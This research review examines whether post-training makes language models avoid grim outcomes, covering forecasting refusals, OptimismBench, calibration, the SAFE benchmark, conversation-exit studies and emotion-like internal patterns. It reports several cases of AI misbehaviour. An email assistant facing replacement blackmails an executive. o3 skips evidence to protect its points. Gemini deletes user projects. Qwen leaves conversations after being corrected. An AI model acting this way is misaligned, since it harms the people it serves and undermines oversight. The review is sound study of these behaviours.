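By 2025, refusals to forecast had become uncommon. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) sought 3,800 forecasts from each of four models. GPT-4o refused most often, at 4.3%, and Llama 3.1 405B least often, at 0.8%. Of the 419 missing forecasts, 38% came from a prompt that invited the models to abstain if they could not forecast the question. Hedging was more common than refusal, with the typical forecast close to 50%. This may not be a fault, because an honest forecaster with no useful information would also say 50%.

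The remaining refusals can still be selective. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku declined to estimate how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris but gave figures for Donald Trump. This is a small, old model, and the subject is political rather than distressing. But the example shows how refusals can bias a study, because the researchers could plot only the models that gave usable numbers.

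Refusal rates on military subjects vary widely between studies. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) used legitimate questions written by US Army and special forces veterans, and found refusal rates as high as 98.2% among 34 models. In *ARMOR 2025*, refusals were rare. Neither study tested forecasting. In the 2026 study, the researchers also edited a military version of the open model gpt-oss-20b to remove its refusals. Its answer rate rose by 66.5 percentage points, and it did only about 2% worse on other military tasks. The model had therefore been able to answer most of the questions it had refused.

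The best evidence on war forecasts comes from a conflict that broke out after the models' training data ended. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) followed the fighting between Israel, the United States and Iran in February and March 2026. At 11 points in the war, they gave leading models only the news available by then and asked what would happen next, using 42 questions they could later check. They describe models reasoning about deterrence, military costs and material limits, and they don't include refusals among their main findings. At several early points, some models expected escalation before the fighting began.

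After the war started, the models at first expected rapid containment, then came to expect a long war of attrition as more news arrived. The early forecasts may have been biased towards optimism, or they may have been reasonable forecasts that turned out wrong. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with human analysts or with base models, so it is unclear which. Any blind spot was weak, because the models changed their forecasts when the evidence changed.

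ForecastBench offers similar evidence. Some of its questions come from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, so systems that rank highly on the benchmark have to give probabilities about political violence. But nobody has published a comparison of current models' forecasts on deaths with their forecasts on similar but harmless questions.

### Forecasting whether a conflict will get worse

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) found that two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, made large errors in forecasting armed conflict, but the errors don't seem to come from an aversion to predicting deaths. Nemkova asked the models whether deaths in a country's conflict would exceed 130% of their recent level over the next 30 days. The test covered 660 cases in 22 countries, which Nemkova grouped by how many English-language news articles each conflict event received.

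Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan, but it occurred in only 53. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the 120 cases from the countries with the most coverage, which included Israel and Iran, and missed all five escalations that occurred. It did predict escalation elsewhere, and caught about 60% of the real cases in the countries with the least coverage, so its errors depended on the country rather than on whether the subject was war.

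GPT-4o answered "no" 120 times, and 115 of those answers were right. A model that puts the risk at 10% would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question as one that puts it at zero, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o overlooked the danger. Nemkova also reports that a simple statistical formula did better than both models, but the formula used eleven figures about recent violence, while the models had only the country's name and the dates.

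When Nemkova added three months of event counts to the prompt, however, both models did worse overall, although GPT-4o caught three of the five escalations it had missed. A model can therefore use the facts in its prompt poorly even when nothing suggests an aversion. A test for blind spots that supplies all the facts still needs a matched model for comparison, or it will count this kind of failure as avoidance.

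### OptimismBench and its measure

The most direct attempt to find a tilt between good and bad outcomes is by Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, published in July. They wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, small businesses and exercise routines. For each one they asked a model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. They then calculated

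*score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))*

and called a positive score optimistic. Of 16 models, 14 had positive scores, from +4.2 to +16.6. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

The formula does not measure optimism. Rearranged, it is

*score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100*

so it shows only whether the two estimates add up to more or less than 100. A model that gives every venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure scores zero, and so does one that gives 10% and 90%. The paper's opening example of a distorted judgement is a startup with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its score is −15, which counts as pessimistic. In another example, GPT-5.4 gives a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing, and the paper calls this pair pessimistic too.

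A positive score means that a model tends to give an outcome a higher probability when the question names it. Averaging the estimate of success with 100 minus the estimate of failure can show a real tilt toward success or failure, because the two errors cancel if a model adds the same number of points to whatever it is asked about. The last column is calculated from the separate estimates that Cho and Koshiyama published for six models.

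| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Their score | Balanced chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

The original scores span nearly 21 points, while the balanced estimates span about 5. On the balanced estimates, Sonnet, supposedly the most pessimistic of the 16 models, is about level with Haiku and slightly above Gemini Pro, both of which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. They notice part of the problem when they describe GPT-5.4-mini's result as inflation of both estimates rather than true optimism. The scenarios have no known true probabilities, so the balanced estimates can't show which model is right either.

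A model's answer depends on whether someone asks how likely an event is to happen or how likely it is not to happen, and this matters for planning. GPT-5.4-mini may give too high a probability both when an officer asks how likely a dam is to hold and when the officer asks how likely it is to fail. Asking both questions and averaging the chances of failure they imply would remove much of the error.

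The study also contains some mostly incidental evidence on hedging. Cho and Koshiyama treated every answer of exactly 50 as a refusal and excluded it. These made up between 2% and 30% of answers, depending on the model, so at least one model often avoided taking a side, even on questions as mild as whether someone will keep exercising.

In a smaller trial with ten scenarios, seven models rated how strongly they recommended acting and, separately, how strongly they recommended the alternative, on a scale where 0 meant a strong recommendation against. Llama-3.3-70B scored −69.6, which means that its two ratings added up to only about 30 out of a possible 200. The model was advising against both options, although the paper interprets this as caution. The alternatives were not always exact opposites, so a third option might sometimes have been best, but such advice would give little help to a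 planner who has to choose between the two.

When the researchers added a sentence of good news to a scenario, the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet rose by 13 to 15 points. A sentence of bad news lowered them by only 7 to 10. People sometimes give good news more weight than bad in a similar way. However, the good news may have been stronger evidence, so a better-controlled test is needed to show whether the models have a bias toward good news.

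### What changed between base model and assistant

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models with their assistant versions, the closest this research comes to a matched comparison. Post-training raised the score in all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points, and lowered it in all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points. It also raised the score of a small Gemma model by 53.5 points and lowered that of a Mistral model by 2.8. The Mistral result means little, because the base version gave a readable answer only about 11% of the time. Two of the Llama base models gave readable answers only about 60% of the time.

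The paper concludes that post-training determines whether a model is optimistic, but it reports only the combined score for these pairs, which doesn't show whether any model became more optimistic. In Llama-3.1-70B, the two estimates added up to about 97 before post-training and 112 after. The increase could come from higher estimates of success, which would be optimism, or higher estimates of failure, which would be pessimism.

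Post-training changed how well the two estimates fit together, but with no consistent benefit or harm. On average, the sum moved closer to 100 in five of the eleven pairs and further from it in six. The change also differs between companies' methods, because the Llama and Qwen models moved in opposite directions, so it is unlikely that something common to all post-training pushes probabilities one way. Refusal training might still do so in some models, but these scenarios are a poor test of that because nobody dies in them.

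### Post-training and calibration

Researchers often measure calibration by grouping a model's answers by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

Most studies suggest that post-training makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their assistant versions. The assistants were 3.7% more accurate on average, but their calibration error was 13.1% higher. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7% to the calibration error.

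*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base model and a version trained only to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a version that had also gone through preference tuning was significantly worse. The paper's explanation is that learning to predict text rewards a model for matching the true probabilities, whereas preference tuning does not. The comparison helps locate the cause because it separates the stages of post-training better than the other comparisons do, but it covers only one small model, and preference tuning can teach many things besides refusal. The paper also found that base models lost their calibration when they reasoned before answering, so post-training does not explain every loss of calibration.

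Developers' tests may add to the problem. Most give no credit for "I don't know", as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. A model that is 20% sure of an answer therefore earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards has a similar effect, because it doesn't distinguish a confident mistake from a cautious guess. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), it can worsen calibration even while accuracy improves. Both pressures favour confident answers in the same models that refusal training pushes towards silence on certain subjects.

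There is also evidence that post-training can improve calibration. Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, found that it cut the calibration error of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.65 to 0.28 on maths questions, though this is only one small model. The post-trained version also had a different fault. When Cataneo gave it an outside confidence estimate of about 25% and then asked in ordinary conversation how confident it was, its answers averaged 65%.

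Stronger evidence comes from training that rewards good forecasts. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train an existing Qwen model, which could search for information, on about 2,100 forecasting questions. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it submitted forecasts on nearly 100% of questions, up from 79%. It outperformed every leading model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5. Error also fell by 30–40% in other versions of the experiment, including one without search. So post-training that scores forecasts can correct both missing and badly calibrated ones, much as a larger reward for answer quality could outweigh a penalty on a useful thought.

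### Separating refusal training from the rest

These comparisons between base models and assistants can't isolate the effect of refusal training, because the models differ in all of post-training. Calibration error also doesn't distinguish probabilities that are too high from ones that are too low, and most of these studies measured it on questions with known answers rather than on future events. Post-training could make a model greatly underestimate the chance of floods without visibly changing its calibration on arithmetic.

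A better experiment would finish post-training the same partly trained model twice, once with the refusal examples and once without them. The materials released by the Olmo 3 team would make this possible. Researchers would then ask both versions about pairs of equally likely events, one grimmer than the other, such as a flood killing more than ten people and a festival selling more than ten thousand tickets. They would ask every question both ways round to cancel out the tendency that OptimismBench found, and count refusals and answers of 50% separately.

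This would also avoid the Brier score's weakness on rare disasters. If the two versions differ only in refusal training, researchers can compare their stated probabilities directly. They could see a drop from 10% to 2% on floods, with no change on festivals, the same day. They would need to wait for real floods only if they wanted to know which version was more accurate.

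## Tests of whether models avoid unwelcome evidence and upsetting exchanges

In the most direct test so far, leading models did not avoid bad news. They looked for hidden faults more often when the faults would be more serious, and price was the main deterrent. Some models leave upsetting conversations when they have the option, but a model can do this after reasoning well about the subject. The result most like a blind spot comes from a small model that judges earthquake damage. When a researcher weakened a fear-like pattern inside it, the model missed every unsafe building in the test.

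### Inspect or launch

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SAFE, in which a model plays a professional about to launch an AI system, such as an assistant that helps sort emergency patients. The model can inspect safety evidence first or launch at once. If it inspects the evidence, it then chooses to halt, proceed, or launch with a partial fix. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and a cancelled one earns nothing.

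The 900 scenarios combine five fields of work, three chances of a fault (10%, 40% and 70%), four levels of severity, five consequences of asking for the evidence and three ways of presenting it. Asking either deducts 0, 10, 30 or 60 points or, according to a warning in the scenario, triggers a mandatory review that may cancel the project.

The least severe faults are typically mislabelled settings that affect nobody. Faults at the next level make output slightly worse in about 2% of cases, and a patch is available after launch. Medium faults noticeably reduce accuracy in about 15% of cases. The most severe faults are biases against a protected group, with error rates 34% above normal.

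Each model received every scenario five times. The table shows how often, in percent, the models inspected a named report when the prompt offered one.

| Model | Overall | Lowest severity | Highest severity | 10% chance of a fault | 70% chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.3 | 15 | 89 | 40 | 53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4 | 39 | near 100 | 60 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3 | 51 | 98 | 60 | 81 |
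| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3 | 85 | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 |

All four models inspected more when the possible news was worse, whereas an aversion to bad news should have made them inspect less. The most severe faults also carry a legal risk, so the models may have been responding partly to that risk.

The models usually acted on what they found, too. When a fault was serious enough to require halting, both Claude models always halted, GPT-5.5 did so 93.8% of the time and o3 88.0%. They handled minor faults less well. When they chose a partial fix, GPT-5.5 and o3 described it only vaguely in more than 90% of their explanations, and Opus did so in 64%. A planner that notices a danger but plans nothing definite to address it still leaves a gap in the plan.

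### When skipping makes sense

A model that skips the report isn't necessarily avoiding it, because the report can cost more than it is worth. Suppose a hidden fault always makes the launch fail, and a model that finds one always halts. If p is the chance of a fault and c is the price of inspecting, the average results are

*skip: 100(1 − p) − 150p*

*inspect: 100(1 − p) − c*

Inspecting has an expected advantage of 150p − c points, where p is the chance of a fault and c is the price of inspecting. It is therefore worthwhile when the price is below 15 points at a 10% chance of a fault, 60 points at 40% and 105 points at 70%. An ideal planner would inspect at only the two lowest prices when the chance is 10% and at all four when it is 70%, so its inspection rate would rise by 50 percentage points. The tested models' rates rose by at most 21 percentage points, and o3 inspected slightly less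 often at 70% than at 40%.

This makes the models look rather indifferent to probability, which is how Tafveez reads the result. But the calculation treats every fault as fatal, and half of the scenarios describe faults that are not, such as a mislabelled setting, which doesn't justify paying for a report. If faults at the two lower levels never cause a failure, the ideal planner's rate rises by only about 25 points on average, not far above the rises for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet.

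The same correction shows that o3, the model that skipped inspection most often, was close to the best policy for earning points. Across the scenarios where inspecting deducted points, the ideal planner would inspect between 38% and 54% of the time, depending on what it does when it has nothing to gain or lose. o3's overall rate of 48.3% falls within that range, though the comparison is rough because it leaves out the mandatory reviews. Opus inspected 85% of the time even when the typical fault was harmless, so it must often have given up points for reports it could not use.

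Tafveez also edited individual scenarios in which a model had skipped the inspection. Making the inspection free changed the decision in 91–100% of cases, and making the possible fault more severe changed it in 79–100%. Raising the chance of a fault to 70% changed only 9% of o3's decisions, 19% of GPT-5.5's and 30% of Sonnet's, compared with 66% of Opus's. The low figures are less surprising given that models skipped most often when the possible fault was minor, and a minor fault gives little reason to inspect even when it is likely.

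### Price, duty and the threat of cancellation

People sometimes avoid facts that would require them to act, and Tafveez tested whether models do the same. In 50 scenarios, the evidence was in old project records, which the model could read either for free or for 60 points. Some prompts gave the model no duty to act. Others required it to fix any problem it found, and some of these added that the work might delay or cancel the project. The table shows the percentage of the time that models read the records.

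| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Free, duty to fix, possible cancellation | 100 | 40 | 100 | 90 |
| 60 points, no duty | 33 | 18 | 72 | 32 |
| 60 points, duty to fix, possible cancellation | 55 | little change | 96 | little change |

The 60-point deduction for the records deterred all four models. Some of that reluctance is reasonable, since the records are worth less than 60 points when the chance of a fault is 10% and exactly 60 points when it is 40%.

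The duty alone did little to deter the models from reading the records. When reading was free and the prompt required a fix but did not mention cancellation, o3 still read them 86% of the time and Sonnet 96%. When reading cost 60 points, the duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus read more. Tafveez suggests that the duty made reading seem like part of the job rather than optional. These models didn't behave like the people who leave free information unread so they can choose selfishly.

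o3 is a partial exception, because the threat of cancellation cut its rate from 86% to 40%. Whether that was a mistake depends on the fault. If a fault would make the launch fail, cancelling is better than launching, so the threat is no reason to stay ignorant. With a minor fault, ignorance can pay. A model that doesn't know about the fault launches and earns 100 points, while a model that finds it may lose the launch. At a 40% chance of a minor fault, not looking is worth up to 40 points. The 50 scenarios included minor faults, but unless they made up most of the set, they can't explain a drop this large.

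The results from the edited scenarios support the same conclusion. Removing the duty changed 64% of o3's 25 decisions to skip, compared with 8% of Sonnet's 25 and none of GPT-5.5's 23. Opus had no such decisions to edit. The edit may also have removed the threat of cancellation, so the changes can't be attributed to the duty alone. Overall, o3 seems to have been protecting its points, a form of strategic ignorance unrelated to distressing content.

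### Reasons given for skipping

Each model had to explain its choice in three to five sentences, and another language model sorted the explanations by type. It classed at least 99% of the explanations for skipping as weighing costs and benefits, and none as strategic ignorance, meaning a claim that it is better not to know. For these explanations, it checked for strategic ignorance first, so any that fit both categories would have been classed as strategic ignorance. Two people who sorted a sample of 90 explanations agreed with its classifications more than 90% of the time.

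The absence is still weak evidence about the models' motives. The definition was strict, since it required the model to present ignorance as an advantage. The prompts gave a price, a probability and payoffs, so a model with any motive could easily write that the price was too high. The required format also had the model give its decision before its reasons.

The explanations were also unreliable in other ways. Tafveez took cases where models had decided to skip vague background records and changed the prompt to mention a named report that might exist. This changed 48–80% of the decisions, depending on the model, but only 20–68% of the new explanations mentioned the difference. Sonnet's explanations acknowledged a higher probability more than 90% of the time, though it changed only 30% of its decisions. As with models penalised for what they write, the stated reasons can differ from the real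 ones.

SAFE has two larger limits as a test for blind spots. First, it tells the model that evidence exists and what it costs, whereas a model planning an evacuation would have to notice for itself that it had never seen the flood map. Second, although the benchmark includes a medical setting, none of its standard faults involves a death, so a model could get a perfect score and still be averse to thinking about drowning.

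### Models that leave the conversation

Upsetting material is more common in ordinary chats. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models three ways to leave a conversation: calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a direct question about whether they wanted to leave. Three open models continued people's real ChatGPT conversations and left between 0.28% and 32% of them, depending on the model and the method.

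Those rates are probably too high. The direct question produced many false exits, and models left more often when a different model had written the earlier replies. Ensign and colleagues estimate that the true rates range from about 0.06% to 7%.

The researchers examined 8,319 cases in which the small model Qwen2.5-7B chose to leave a conversation, to see what prompted it. Many involved harmful requests, abusive users or legal risk. Others involved horror, dark subjects, disgusting things or strong emotion. The model sometimes left discussions of mental health or even writer's block, giving the reason that it had difficulty with such an emotional topic. It also left some conversations after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, on the grounds that it could no longer be relied on for accurate information. If the emergency officer pointed out that the plan left out the care home, a model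 like this might end the session instead of fixing the plan.

Larger and better-known models left conversations less often. The researchers wrote 1,630 test prompts based on these cases, and about 90% of the prompts were harmful requests. OpenAI's models left at a median rate of 1.7%, Anthropic's at 2.2% and open models at 3.9%.

Leaving also differs from refusing. In up to 13% of the real conversations, a model left even though it would not have refused the request. Jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into not refusing, made two Qwen models refuse less but leave more. On the test prompts, they raised the rate of leaving without refusing from at most 2% to as much as 34%. Editing one of the two, Qwen3-8B, to remove its refusals raised this rate to as much as 31%, but only with some ways of leaving. With the direct question, two of three edited models left less often. Removing refusals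 from a model, as researchers did with a military version of gpt-oss-20b, may therefore leave another kind of avoidance in place.

### Leaving is not the same as not thinking

A model that leaves because a topic is too dark has recognised that the topic is dark. When Ensign and colleagues asked the model directly whether it wanted to leave, it had already replied to the user, so it had finished any thinking the reply needed. In the dam example, leaving is most like withholding an answer, because the officer loses the rest of the session but knows that it has stopped.

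A model that leaves a conversation could still damage a long piece of planning. If it tends to leave when the conversation reaches the deaths at the care home, the finished part of the plan will cover only what came earlier, such as routes and fuel. Someone who used that part without noticing where the session ended would have a plan that doesn't address the deaths.

No known study connects the two kinds of avoidance. A simple test would be to give many models the same grim planning tasks twice, once with the option to leave and once without. If the models that left most often also wrote the least detailed plans when they had to stay, but planned as well as the other models on cheerful versions of the tasks, the two habits would probably share a cause. If not, leaving rates would be useless as a warning sign of blind spots.

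Anthropic lets two Claude models end some conversations in a commercial product. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 showed a consistent aversion to harm in tests before release. The model showed apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and introduced the option as an easy precaution in case it does.

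Claude's ability to end a chat is an unlikely source of planning gaps because the rules restrict its use. Claude may end a chat only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed. It must not do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. If Claude does end a chat, the user can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Claude should never end a chat because an officer's questions about a flood become grim.

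*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* asked leading models to design experiments that place an AI system in an impossible task. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the system a way to leave in 29% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 18% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%. In 21% of cases, Claude also added a distress monitor that would end the session or, rarely, ease the pressure. These additions may be good practice, but if they ended most sessions before the pressure became extreme, safety researchers would have few examples of how agents behave under extreme pressure, which is where they most need data.

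### What happens to ability when the distress goes

Some developers may prefer to train a model not to react to upsetting exchanges at all. When Soligo and colleagues trained away Gemma's outbursts of frustration, its test scores did not fall. This is evidence against a general loss of ability, which could easily be mistaken for a blind spot. But most of the tests include little distressing material, so they may miss a blind spot specific to such material.

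The exception is EmoBench, which measures how well a model understands emotional situations and applies that understanding. A model that had learned to avoid unhappy subjects should do worse on it, and Gemma did not. This is only modest evidence against a planning blind spot, because understanding why someone is upset takes less reasoning than planning for a night-time flood.

Gemma's outbursts were mostly a response to being rejected and to seeing its own failed attempts. When the researchers gave it the same impossible puzzles but replied "Continue" or "Okay" instead of telling it that it was wrong, its frustration stayed low and flat. When they kept the rejections but hid Gemma's earlier replies, about 14% of its responses were highly frustrated by the fifth round, compared with about 80% in the full conversation. Training away these outbursts therefore differs from training a model to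 avoid a grim subject, and it may not carry the same risk.

Such outbursts can also do harm. A Gemini model told a user that it would no longer respond to messages that only said its answer was wrong. Users have reported that Gemini deleted whole projects after similar episodes. An officer who has to correct a plan six times would be better off with the calmer model.

Ordinary post-training changes these reactions, in different directions for different companies' models. Soligo and colleagues had several models continue a partly written reply that did not yet show any emotion. The base version of Gemma wrote something highly frustrated 2% of the time, and the post-trained version did so 6% of the time. The post-trained versions of Qwen and Olmo never did. The base models of all three families behaved similarly, so the difference probably comes from post-training, though the researchers could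 not tell which part of it.

Only the training on pairs reduced Gemma's frustration; training it to imitate 650 calm replies did not, and one version of that imitation training slightly increased it.

### Emotion-like patterns and judgements of danger

Suppressing such states is a concern because they may carry useful information. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 messages from a user who had taken a painkiller, and changed only the dose. Before Claude began its reply, the pattern for fear tracked the danger, growing stronger as the dose rose towards a life-threatening level, while the pattern for calm grew weaker.

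Sofroniew and colleagues found that changing the patterns altered Claude's decisions. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and could blackmail the executive responsible. An early version of the model did so 22% of the time. Strengthening the pattern for desperation raised the rate to 72%, and strengthening the one for calm lowered it to zero. Weakening the pattern for nervousness also increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few of its usual moral reservations.

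A moderate increase in anger led to more blackmail, but a large one made the model reveal the executive's affair to the whole company, which destroyed its only leverage. So an emotion-like pattern can make a planner skip a step it would normally take. This planning failure came from too much of a negative state, though, while a trained aversion would more likely involve too little.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on photographs of buildings after an earthquake. The model described the damage and rated each building as safe, restricted or unsafe. Of the 65 buildings, 37 were unsafe. The model normally identified only 10 of these, and it never rated a building unsafe when it wasn't.

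Zhou used pictures without structural damage to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separated frightening scenes from neutral ones. Zhou then added or subtracted a small amount of that direction while the model judged the buildings.

| Condition | Unsafe buildings caught, of 37 | False alarms, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 |
| No change | 10 | 0 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 |

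Neither a random direction of the same size nor a direction for happiness had a significant effect, so the result depended on fear or threat in particular.

To find out whether fear made the model see better or just made it readier to raise an alarm, Zhou used signal detection theory. If H is the share of unsafe buildings the model catches and F is the share of other buildings it wrongly calls unsafe, then

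*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The first quantity, d′, measures how well the model tells the two groups apart. The second, c, measures how much evidence it requires before it calls a building unsafe. Adding fear lowered c from 1.35 to −0.16, so the model required far less evidence. It also lowered d′ from 1.52 to 1.03, so the model did not get better at telling the buildings apart.

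A model with the fear direction subtracted may have the relevant evidence but never reach the point of acting on it, like the forecaster who puts the dam's chance of failure at 2% instead of 10%. When Zhou added fear only while the model was describing the photographs, 94.4% of the effect remained. The omission could therefore begin in the description, before the model reasons about what to do. If so, someone who checked only the reasoning would find nothing wrong.

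This is the best available evidence that weakening a distress-related state can make a model overlook danger, but it comes from a single experiment with a small model and 65 buildings. Zhou changed the model's activity while it ran rather than training it to avoid anything. The direction may also represent the idea of threat more than anything like an emotion, in which case subtracting it removes a concept the task requires. The unaltered model was also poor at the task, with 40% of its ratings correct. To test the blind-spot hypothesis, researchers could measure the same direction before and after refusal training, then test both versions of the model on the photographs.

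### Do these patterns work like emotions?

Researchers can run such a test on open models without waiting for access to a company's model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated part of the Claude study on two open models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B. In both, the main dimension along which the emotion patterns varied correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.76, compared with 0.81 for Claude.

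It is less clear that the patterns do what emotions do in people. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotions in animals and people reorganise attention, motivation and speed of decision, while Claude's patterns change its output without doing so. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the patterns mostly follow whatever is relevant to the next few words, and that the same patterns represent the feelings of Claude, the user and characters in a story. Fear can last long enough to make a person avoid a whole subject, but a pattern that fades within a paragraph is less likely to have that effect on a model.

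*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews the Claude study and two others and concludes that their methods do not separate pleasant and unpleasant states from preferences, value judgements or role-play. In one of the other two studies, researchers asked models which of two past conversations had made them happier. A model could answer consistently by judging which conversation was better, without being in a pleasant or unpleasant state. In the other, a small model learned by trial and reward to cross a maze described in text, where some squares took points away and others added them.

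Whatever these states are, the maze might be a good place to look for a planning blind spot. If the only way to the squares that earn points were across squares that lose points, the maze would become a version of the game in which people stop planning when they come to a large loss.

Evidence from one model suggests that ordinary post-training strengthens some negative states and weakens others. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model on neutral questions and on emotionally difficult ones, such as questions about a user cutting off their family or Claude's feelings about being retired. Post-training had strengthened the patterns for sadness, gloom and brooding, and weakened those for enthusiasm, playfulness and spite. The changes were very similar for both kinds of question (correlation 0.90), though somewhat larger for the difficult ones.

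Anthropic's training strengthened the patterns for sadness and gloom on the difficult questions, whereas it should have weakened them if it had taught Claude to shut out distressing subjects. However, the measurement captures the model's state just before it replies, not how thoroughly it then works through a problem, so a model can show these patterns in response to a flood and still leave the care home out of its plan.
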